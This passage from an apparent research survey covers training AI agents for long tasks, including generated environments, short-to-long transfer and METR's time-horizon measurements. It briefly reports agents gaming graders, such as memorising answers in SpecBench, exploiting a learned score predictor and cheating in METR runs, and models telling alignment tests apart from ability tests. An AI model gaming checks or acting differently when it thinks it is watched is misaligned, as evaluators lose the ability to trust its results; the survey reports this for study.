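An agent trained in a simulator can learn the simulator's mistakes. This risk is especially high in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), where a language model reads the agent's solution and predicts its score to avoid running slow experiments. GRPO then uses that prediction as the reward. Training therefore raises the predicted score, which the researchers acknowledge can differ from the real one. The agent could learn to write experiments that the predictor scores highly but that fail when run. Running a sample of the solutions would reveal this, but it would take some of the time that the method was meant to save.

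### Rebuilding existing software

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the environment company Mechanize, propose replication training for much longer tasks. An agent receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The grader runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results. They suggest starting with small command-line tools for encryption and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

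Barnett and colleagues base their argument on the number of tasks that training would need. DeepSeek-R1 trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. If companies spent a thousand times as much computing on reinforcement learning, about as much as they spend on pre-training, and reused each task as often as DeepSeek did, they would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. Barnett and colleagues round this to 10,000 years. At 160 hours per project, that is about 550,000 month-long projects, far more than experts could write by hand. Existing software is one of the few sources that could supply that many.

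Replication makes grading easier because the original program supplies the right output for any input. It also rewards long, careful work, since an early mistake shows up later as different behaviour. But someone still has to choose inputs that cover what the program does, or an agent can store the answers, as one did with the compiler in SpecBench.

Barnett and colleagues admit that good tests take substantial engineering and that people rarely need an exact copy of existing software. They also doubt that the method would teach high-level management or planning outside software. Their essay proposes the method but reports no training results. Researchers have since given models tasks of this kind as experiments. METR's *Notes* include observations from March 2026 on two runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recreate the card games Slay the Spire and Balatro as text programs.

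### Turning real sessions into tasks

Invented requests can miss what people ask for. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the prompts for its tasks came from the internet or from models, even where the environments were real. Actual user sessions would be more realistic, but to turn a transcript into an environment, the builder has to recreate the files and tools as they were at the time and decide what would have counted as success.

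DeepSeek later built environments from its own employees' problems with the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes collecting cases where the model failed employees or drew complaints. The pipeline recreates the tools, the user's behavior and the conditions that led to each failure, so the model can attempt the same situation repeatedly. Training on failures keeps the tasks close to the model's weaknesses, but it leaves out things employees never thought to ask for. Alibaba's training on its engineers' coding sessions was simpler because it didn't let the model try again.

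Both companies used employees' sessions. Customers' sessions would be far more varied, but they contain private information, and rebuilding one would require the customer's files as well as the conversation.

### Can a model set a problem it cannot solve?

The tasks a model can write seem limited by its own ability, because it apparently has to be able to solve a problem to write a reference solution. *AutoGym* (2026) gives some support for this. When a model writes a task in one go, models of similar ability can often solve it, and the difficulty comes mostly from convoluted wording.

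Many problems are easier to set than to solve, because the setter can start from the answer and build the problem from it. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be extremely hard.

A generator can create tasks it couldn't solve itself, at least when it can start from the solution and work backwards. SWE-smith shows this with a method that uses no model, only a simple program that makes random changes to code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to fix 255 of the 1,000 resulting bugs, though some of those failures may come from unclear bug reports. The program couldn't have fixed any of the bugs by reasoning about them, but each fix was known in advance because it was the reverse of the change the program had made.

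*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) extends this beyond code. It takes mechanisms that are already solved and places them in varied settings where the agent has to act. Because the mechanisms are solved, a program can compute the right answer. *AutoGym* plans each task in a blueprint before generating it, and reports that some of the generated tasks remain difficult for frontier models.

A generator can also make a task harder by making its world bigger. *ProgAgent* (2026) describes 215 environments, each generated at four sizes with the same tools. When DeepSeek V4 Pro called those tools directly, the share of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 95% in the smallest version to 42% in the largest. When it could write programs to call the tools, the share stayed above 87%. Most of the added difficulty therefore came from fetching many pages of records, which a short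 script can do. The larger version would do little to train planning or judgement.

Building backwards also works only when the generator can start from the answer. For example, it can remove a line of code and make restoring it the task. It is harder to start from a good business strategy and construct a situation where that strategy is the right one, because somebody still has to judge whether other strategies would have been better.

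### What automatic checks miss

One successful attempt proves that a task is solvable, as long as the agent didn't cheat. Harvested and planted bugs come with a known solution. An invented task may not, and the longer it is, the more places it can be broken. Suppose each feature of a generated application has a 97% chance of working, independently of the others. A task that relies on 5 features then has an 86% chance of being solvable, and one that relies on 50 has only a 22% chance. Models also solve long tasks less often, so there are fewer successful attempts to confirm which ones are solvable.

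Companies respond by adding more checks. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek has several different agents attempt each task, then has another agent inspect the environment and the attempts for errors, unfair grading and ways to cheat. This costs much less than having a person solve the task blind, but agents built on similar models may miss the same problems.

*Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps people involved for that reason. It describes a system that generates web design tasks and admits only those that pass five layers of verification. The standard for admission is set by comparison with experts' judgements. During training, the system withdraws an environment if the judging model's scores drift from a separate reference signal.

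Even a solvable task with a correct solution can reward poor work. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' fixes that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. Those tasks come from real repositories and people have checked them, so generating hundreds of thousands more in the same way would reproduce the problem on a larger scale. The *Notes* also describe a study from November 2026 in which recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from ability tests, often because the environment looked fake. If models can also recognise generated training environments, they may learn some habits that they apply only there.

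Deciding whether a task is worth setting seems to be the hardest part to automate. In one of METR's latest tests of abilities that matter for automating AI research, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that they are weak at grading open-ended work as well as setting it.

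Evaluations and training environments both need a task, a setting and a grader. But METR's staff presumably wanted designs that would reveal something new about AI systems, whereas a training task only has to be something a model can learn from, and even a routine example among 100,000 planted bugs can meet that standard. The result is therefore stronger evidence against automating the design of unusual, open-ended tasks than against mass-producing familiar ones.

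Chinese companies that release open models describe in some detail how they use their own models to build environments, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less. The closest public figures are for research work in general. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. Much of environment building is ordinary software engineering, so agents this capable could probably do a good deal of it, leaving people to decide which tasks are worth building and whether the graders are fair.

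## Does training on short tasks carry over to long ones?

If skills learned on short tasks also work on long ones, AI companies can train mostly on tasks like the date bug and need only a few long environments for testing and a little final training. If they don't, every increase in task length requires new environments, new graders and more expensive attempts.

Experiments so far suggest that skills partly carry over from short tasks to long ones. Training on short tasks makes individual steps more reliable, which should help a model complete longer tasks. But models trained only on isolated steps have usually done badly when they had to connect many of them.

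### From errors per step to task length

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability q and can't repair its errors. It then completes H steps with probability q^H. Setting this to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length it completes half the time:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(q)

If an agent completes each step with 99% reliability, H, the task length it completes half the time, is about 69 steps. At 99.9%, H is about 693. When errors are rare, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so a tenfold cut in errors makes H about ten times longer. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the length. At 99% reliability per step, the agent can complete only about 22 steps if it must succeed 80% of the time.

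Sinha and colleagues used this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing down when it isn't. To see why, suppose each generation of models makes a quarter as many errors per step as the one before:

| Generation | Errors per step | Steps completed half the time | Pass rate on a 20-step test | Pass rate on a 500-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 17 | 44% | about 0% |
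| 2 | 1% | 69 | 82% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 277 | 95% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 1,109 | 99% | 73% |

Progress on the 20-step test seems nearly finished by the third generation. The pass rate on the 500-step test barely changes for two generations, then rises from 0.7% to 29%. Yet the task length that models complete half the time grows about fourfold every generation. A sudden rise in the pass rate at one fixed length is therefore weak evidence of a sudden improvement in ability.

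The formula assumes that a model is as reliable on step 500 as on step 5, and that long tasks require no additional skills. Under those assumptions, training on short tasks looks sufficient, because anything that reduces errors per step also lengthens the tasks a model can complete.

### Does reliability hold up as a task goes on?

The first assumption can fail. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, described earlier, models that answered without reasoning became less accurate as the task went on.

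Larger models lasted for many more turns. This is surprising because the test requires no outside knowledge, and people often assume that larger models do better by knowing more. Combining several answers from a smaller model didn't give the same benefit.

However, increasing model size solved only part of the problem. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the researchers replaced the earlier answers with correct ones, but they still got worse when the researchers planted errors instead.

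Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with a history full of wrong answers as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Or the models may have ignored their earlier answers because their reasoning started afresh each turn. Removing old turns from the history helped models that don't reason, which gives the second explanation some support.

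Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could complete within one turn. Without it, none of the models they tested managed more than six steps at 80% accuracy, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. With it, the results were:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

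DeepSeek-R1 is some of the best evidence that training on short tasks can carry over to long ones. Its reasoning training used separate questions with a single answer each, yet it handled far longer sums than DeepSeek-V3, the version without that training. Answering those questions took few turns but many tokens, so the model had already practised keeping track of a long calculation.

Newer models can do well on longer tasks even when individual steps are unreliable. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave agents chains of table operations, such as sorting and filtering, with two possible actions at each step. On chains of 16 actions, Qwen3-8B completed none of 20 tasks. The newer and larger Qwen3.8-27B completed 16 of the 20, with no training on these tasks and with reasoning turned off.

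Qwen3.8-27B was right only 82% of the time when tested on single choices from the fifth step on. Under the formula, it would then have at most a 9% chance of finishing a task, but it finished 80% of them. All 20 of its attempts included at least one wrong call. The tools rejected these calls without damaging anything, and the agent could make up to 32 calls, so it could try again. Mistakes with real tools are often harder to recover from. The frontier models in METR's tests, described in the next section, now complete far longer tasks than these.

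### Training on short tasks and testing on longer ones

Some experiments vary the length of the training tasks while keeping each step easy. Motwani and colleagues used their chains of school arithmetic problems. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list. Both groups trained small models with versions of GRPO and rewarded only the final answer. Nie and colleagues instead trained models to imitate correct actions.

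| Steps in the task | Training length | Test length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 1 | 5 | 3.6% before training, 3.9% after |
| Arithmetic problems | 1, rising to 5 | 5 | 3.6% before, 9.8% after |
| Arithmetic problems | 1, rising to 5 | 8 | 0% before, 2.2% after |
| Data-structure operations | 1 | up to 30 | Little or no gain |
| Data-structure operations | 5–10 | up to 30 | Large gain, but accuracy still falls with length |
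| Table operations (imitation) | 4 | 4, 8 and 16 | 20, 5 and 0 tasks completed out of 20 |
| Table operations (imitation) | 16 | 16 | 17 tasks completed out of 20 |

Training on single arithmetic problems raised the model's accuracy on them from 82.8% to 86.8%. By the formula, accuracy on chains of five should then have risen from 39% to 49%, but actual accuracy stayed at about 4%. This supports Motwani and colleagues' view that solving long chains requires skills beyond those needed for single problems.

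The order of training also mattered. Accuracy on chains of five fell to zero when the model trained on a mix of all five lengths from the start, with the same amount of computing. Starting with short chains and adding longer ones worked better because the model had enough successes to learn from at each stage.

He et al. found that practice on connected operations also preserved or improved accuracy on single ones, so skills carried over more easily from long tasks to short ones than the other way round. The difference was largest when a later step had to combine results from several earlier branches. Models were already almost perfect at the individual operations in those tasks, but when they were trained only on single operations, their accuracy quickly fell to near zero as the tasks got longer. Reinforcement learning also carried over to longer tasks better than imitating worked solutions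 did.

The table experiments suggest one reason for these failures. Each action added another table to what the agent could see. When Nie and colleagues hid the contents of every table except the one needed for the next action, the small model trained on four-action tasks completed all 20 eight-action tasks and 18 of the 16-action tasks. It had learned the actions but couldn't pick out the relevant information from a fuller screen. Hiding the other tables also hinted at the right action, so the model had more help than an agent normally would.

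Nie and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. After training on tasks of up to 24 actions, the model completed 26 of 30 attempts at short tasks but only 5 of 30 at tasks of 41 to 100 actions. Longer ScienceWorld tasks also involve different kinds of experiments, so length may not be the only cause of this gap. Training on a mixture of lengths raised the accuracy of individual choices from 70% to 82%, but successful attempts fell from 46 to 27 out of 90, so better choices at each step don't guarantee better results over a whole task.

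A company may not need equal numbers of long and short tasks. Motwani and colleagues found that a training set with moderately more short chains than long ones worked as well as an even mix, but needed more compute. If this also holds for agents, companies could partly make up for a shortage of long environments by training longer on the ones they have.

### Lengthening attempts during training

Training runs limit how many turns an agent can take in each attempt. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested different limits while training an agent to answer questions with a search engine. With a limit of 10 turns, the agent learned quickly at first, but then training collapsed. Training was stable with a limit of 5, but progress levelled off.

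Raising the limit in stages did better than either. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 38.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 34.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 18.8% before training. The gains elsewhere were small. On WebArena's simulated websites, the success rate rose from 22% to 26%, which is two more tasks out of 50. In a crafting game, the agent solved one of the three deepest tasks instead of none.

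*Long-MDR* (2026), which describes an agent that does research with text and images, reports a similar pattern on longer attempts. Training starts with a lower turn limit and gradually raises it to 75. When the limit was fixed at 75 turns in an earlier stage of training, performance eventually declined.

Raising the turn limit stops helping once attempts are long enough for the tasks. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, found this plateau on AppWorld's simulated apps and on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. Their method sets the next limit slightly above the number of turns within which 90% of the agent's recent successes finished. Whether the limit started at 10 turns or 50, it settled in the range where more turns no longer helped. The method used up to 25% fewer tokens than other schedules and had the highest success rates.

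These methods make it easier for agents to learn from long tasks, but agents still need long tasks to train on. An agent that can fix the date bug in 30 turns won't learn to manage a month-long project just because its limit is raised to 3,000 turns.

Motwani and colleagues prove that lengthening tasks gradually can avoid the exponential growth in attempts described earlier. In their simplified setting, the number of attempts needed per update grows only in proportion to task length. The proof assumes that the model masters each length before moving to the next and doesn't forget it. This is easier to arrange with arithmetic chains because a program can generate them at any length. A builder of realistic environments would need suitable tasks at many lengths between a bug fix and a month-long project.

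### Shortening the horizon

Another option is to change the training method so that a long task behaves more like a short one. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using simulated robots that learned from recorded movements. To see whether more data alone would be enough for long tasks, they used up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times as many as usual. None of four standard methods could solve all the tasks, and all four failed completely at arranging eight cubes. Making the neural network up to 35 times larger wasn't enough either.

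They traced much of the difficulty to the critic. Critics are commonly trained to match their prediction at each step to their own prediction one step later, so errors build up along the chain. To isolate this effect, they used a simple lock where the agent had to learn the right choice at each of 256 to 4,096 steps, and they trained and tested the agent at the same length. As the lock got longer, a critic that compared predictions 64 steps apart held up better than one that compared neighbouring steps.

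Subgoals helped in a different way, because the robot only had to work out how to reach the next one. Only the method that combined subgoals with longer comparisons made real progress on all four robot tasks, though it didn't master every one.

These results don't transfer directly to language models. GRPO has no critic, so it doesn't build up this kind of error. Using subgoals transfers more easily, and *HiMAC* (2026) describes a version for language-model agents. If an agent could divide a long project into parts that each resemble a familiar short task, much of its short-task training would become useful. It would still have to learn how to choose the parts and combine the results.

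### Will reinforcement learning have a "GPT-3 moment"?

Barnett and colleagues, who proposed replication training, predicted in 2025 that training across thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to unfamiliar tasks. They compared this to the change that came with GPT-3 in 2020. Earlier language models usually needed extra training for each task, while GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. They argued that reinforcement learning was still at the earlier stage, because companies trained models on narrow tasks and the resulting skills didn't carry over to other tasks.

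To support the comparison, they estimate that writing GPT-3's training text would have taken people tens of thousands of years, while solving DeepSeek-R1's training problems would have taken about six. On this view, the narrowness of early reinforcement learning is weak evidence about what would happen with a thousand times as much variety.

The main objection is that environments cover much less of the world than text does. People write about almost everything, but a company can build environments only for tasks that somebody can simulate and grade. So adding environments may make a model better at software and office applications without helping it do other work. Toby Ord similarly expects reinforcement learning to make models narrower.

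Some evidence supports the objection. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that after ordinary GRPO training on 8,000 coding tasks, models struggled or got worse on unfamiliar long-text tasks. Training on single arithmetic problems lowered accuracy on Motwani and colleagues' logic test from 22.9% to 12.4%. METR found that none of the evaluations recent models designed were useful, which also fits the objection because good design is hard to grade automatically.

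But the same logic test also provides evidence for transfer. Training on chains of arithmetic problems raised accuracy on it to 47.1%, though the training included no logic problems. On the 2024 AIME, the same training raised accuracy from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. Accuracy on geometry problems, however, fell slightly.

Experiments with agents also show transfer between related kinds of computer work:

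- *KLong* (2026) describes an agent trained for PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce research papers. It also improved on four other agent benchmarks.
- *T1* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on terminal tasks added 4.3 points on a benchmark of long terminal tasks and 9.7 points on one of hard terminal tasks. The two benchmarks score attempts differently, so the gains aren't directly comparable.
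- *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026), from Microsoft, describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained in twelve environments, whose average score across 14 sets of tests rose from 36.5% to 67.1%. Practising one type of interface control in many different designs also helped with unfamiliar types and on the open web.

The Microsoft results also show that environments need to be detailed as well as varied. Training on simplified environments lowered accuracy on live websites in the same subject areas from 80% to 75%, while training on detailed ones raised it to 85%.

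This evidence supports a limited version of the prediction. Training can teach habits that help with related tasks, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether training on software tasks would help an agent run a hiring process or negotiate with suppliers. Most of the evidence that training on isolated steps fails comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may well generalize better.

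Even if the prediction is right, short tasks may not be enough. Barnett and colleagues want training to include long software projects, which they hope will teach models to notice earlier mistakes and keep working carefully for long periods. Their argument is mainly about variety, but thousands of different environments could still contain only ten-minute tasks.

### What short tasks leave out

Wang and colleagues call a task long if its result depends on remembering information, keeping track of how parts depend on one another, or recovering from problems over repeated interactions. By this definition, the number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of whether a task is long, because an agent that keeps failing can turn a 20-step task into an 80-step attempt without practising anything new.

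Note-taking is one skill that short tasks may never exercise. When the agent fixes the date bug, it still has everything it has learned in its context when it finishes. An agent working for a week can't fit its full history in context, so it has to decide on Monday what to write down for Friday. In a short task, taking notes uses up turns without improving the result, so training could discourage it.

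Short tasks also give an agent little practice at revising a failing plan. Many end before a bad plan has caused serious trouble, or are so small that the agent can start again. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on attempts of different lengths. Agents trained on the shortest attempts, about 4,000 tokens long, tended to give up too early, while those trained on attempts of about 12,000 tokens learned to persist in useful ways.

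Agents trained on attempts of 16,000 tokens were the best at recovering from problems, but they also kept working on tasks that were already finished. On one task with the text editor Vim, they succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts and averaged 23 rounds, while agents trained on attempts half as long succeeded in 5 of 8 and averaged 13. Training on longer attempts therefore has to include tasks where the right decision is to stop.

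Mechanize said in its launch announcement that it also wanted environments to capture abilities such as working without clear criteria for success, coordinating with other people and changing priorities after an interruption. A ten-minute task with one instruction and one test doesn't exercise any of these abilities.

A long task can also go wrong when every decision in it is easy. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, discusses Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. In the original 2025 experiments, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model lost track of the business in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected to the model running out of room for its history. More practice at single stock orders might not prevent them, even if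 it made the orders better.

Researchers know even less about whether finishing one task makes an agent better at a later one. Chen and colleagues found fewer than a dozen papers that test this.

Builders could teach some of these skills without running a full-length task. For example, they could start an agent from a saved point in a month-long project, with a failing plan and three weeks of notes, and reward it for getting the project back on track. The agent would practice reading notes and changing plans in an attempt that might last only an hour. This wouldn't teach it to write good notes, because their value becomes clear only when later work depends on them.

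## Has performance on long tasks grown smoothly or in steps?

The public record looks more like exponential growth that has sped up than like a sudden jump. The measurements are least precise for models released in 2026, because those models can do some of the hardest tasks in the main test. This makes it hard to tell whether performance jumped among them.

### What each answer would look like

Suppose models complete one-hour tasks half the time today, and that this length doubles every six months. These invented figures show three ways the next two years could go, in hours of human work:

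| | One steady rate | Growth twice as fast after month 6 | Fourfold jump in month 9, then the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Month 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Month 12 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Month 18 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Month 24 | 16 | 128 | 64 |

On a chart with a logarithmic scale, growth at a constant percentage rate is a straight line. An increase in that rate bends the line upwards, while a one-time jump shifts it up without changing its slope.

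At month 18 the faster rate and the jump give the same figure. Telling them apart requires checking whether the gap between later models and the old trend keeps growing. It also requires accurate measurements. If each could be off by a factor of two in either direction, nobody could distinguish the 8 hours from the 16 at month 12.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known record is METR's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. An agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

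probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes k about 0.8. The curve predicts that it succeeds on 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. If GPT-5 had the same 50% horizon but failed only through independent errors at a constant rate, the figures would be 95% and 9%.

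The real curve is flatter because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It may have lacked a skill needed for the tasks it always failed, in which case better coherence wouldn't have helped. A longer time horizon can therefore come from more skill, more coherence, or both.

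METR tries to exclude work that is long only because it repeats. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could divide them up. But its tasks are tidier than most work, with complete instructions and results that a program can score, and they are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people it times start without any background on the task, so a two-hour task is what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

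### The series since 2025

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which steepens even on a logarithmic scale.

Several writers have reported METR's later results. *tdko's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user tdo (2025), gives the figures up to GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* adds the next model. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which led before it. For Claude Mythos Preview, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the 50% figure, and Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the 80% figure.

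| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 h | about 4 h |

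The 50% horizon grew almost eightfold in the ten months from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every 3.4 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months). Before 2024, growth was about threefold a year (doubling every seven or eight months).

Growth in performance on long tasks seems to have sped up gradually. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of about 210 days over the longer record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

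Greenblatt's post also reports no very large jumps in the 50% horizon as companies greatly increased reinforcement learning. There had been a reasonable argument that such an increase would raise the horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes.

Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress had not sped up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a test where models couldn't use outside tools. This may be because reinforcement learning had focused less on that kind of work, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. The faster growth may therefore apply mainly to work that a program can check.

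### How much the error bars hide

Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower, a gap of more than a year of progress even at the recent rate. After GPT-5, the horizon doubled about every five months if the true figure was 5 hours, or every five or six weeks if it was 66.

The largest gain between neighbouring models in the table is from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, where the estimate doubled in two months. With a 3.6-month doubling time, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 over the same period. Given such wide error bars, the difference is far too small to count as a step change.

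The estimates are very uncertain because few of the tasks are long. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, METR has little evidence of where it would start to fail. METR added Mythos in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

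Choices in the analysis also matter more for recent models. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had made recent growth look a little too fast. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. A 20% change is only about a month of progress, so it doesn't alter the overall trend. How METR counts cheating can make a much bigger difference, changing the estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours.

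Growth in the 80% horizon looks more like a step. It barely moved between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, while the 50% horizon doubled, but it then rose ninefold by Mythos. Most practical uses need a success rate closer to 80% than 50%, so users could have experienced a sharper change than the usual chart shows. However, the ninefold rise could have happened in several smaller steps, because the table has no 80% figures for the two models in between. METR also changed its task set during this period.

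METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. According to Newsroom America, the update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. One of the tests of judgement was the evaluation-design task described earlier. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

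Longer tasks should help METR measure time horizons above 16 hours, but timing each task reliably requires several skilled people to finish it. METR will probably have to rely more on estimates of how long tasks take people, which could add errors.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Public tests can only cover models that companies have released. From 12 August to 29 October, four researchers examined Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing, internal forecasts and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

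The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, the researchers judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times.

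They are confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. According to Infobae, they attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without this help. Staff said that AI mostly assisted them and did little research entirely on its own. In informal polls, some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

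METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would significantly limit progress in the next 12 months. The researchers aren't confident in this conclusion, because they changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they learned more. Environments would presumably count as data, but the public findings don't assess them separately.

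Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

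The 1.9 figure may also reflect Anthropic's progress more than that of AI in general. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

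OpenAI's own index supports this caution. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for frontier models since late 2024, although the periods overlap, so Epoch AI's estimate already includes some of the recent speed-up. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, OpenAI's rate means a doubling every 3.7 months, close to the estimate from METR's tasks.

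### Was Claude Mythos a step?

METR compared average growth before and after October 2025. One large jump in the later period would have raised the later average even if the growth rate was unchanged before and after the jump, so we can't tell from the 1.9 figure alone whether growth sped up or jumped once.

According to the blog thezvi, someone could argue for a jump because, among public models alone, Claude Mythos Preview scores well above the trend and the rate of growth otherwise seems unchanged. This pattern disappears once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Those models extend the record beyond Mythos, which is necessary for testing the argument, because growth after a single jump should have returned to the old rate.

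Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5, and including the newest unreleased models raised it to 1.9. This increase is small compared with the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it is only weak evidence of faster growth.

Unreleased models can also make growth look too fast if the chart dates public models by release. Suppose a company releases each model three months after finishing it. A chart that starts with a public model and ends a year later with an unreleased one would show 15 months of progress in 12, which exaggerates the rate by 25%. An error of that size couldn't explain a doubling, but it is larger than the change from 1.7 to 1.9.

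Release dates can also create apparent jumps. If a company's best model doubles its time horizon every four months but the company releases a model only every eight, outsiders see no change for eight months and then a fourfold gain. Mythos could have been an ordinary point on Anthropic's internal trend and still have been a sudden change for everyone else, leaving customers and outside safety researchers little chance to prepare.

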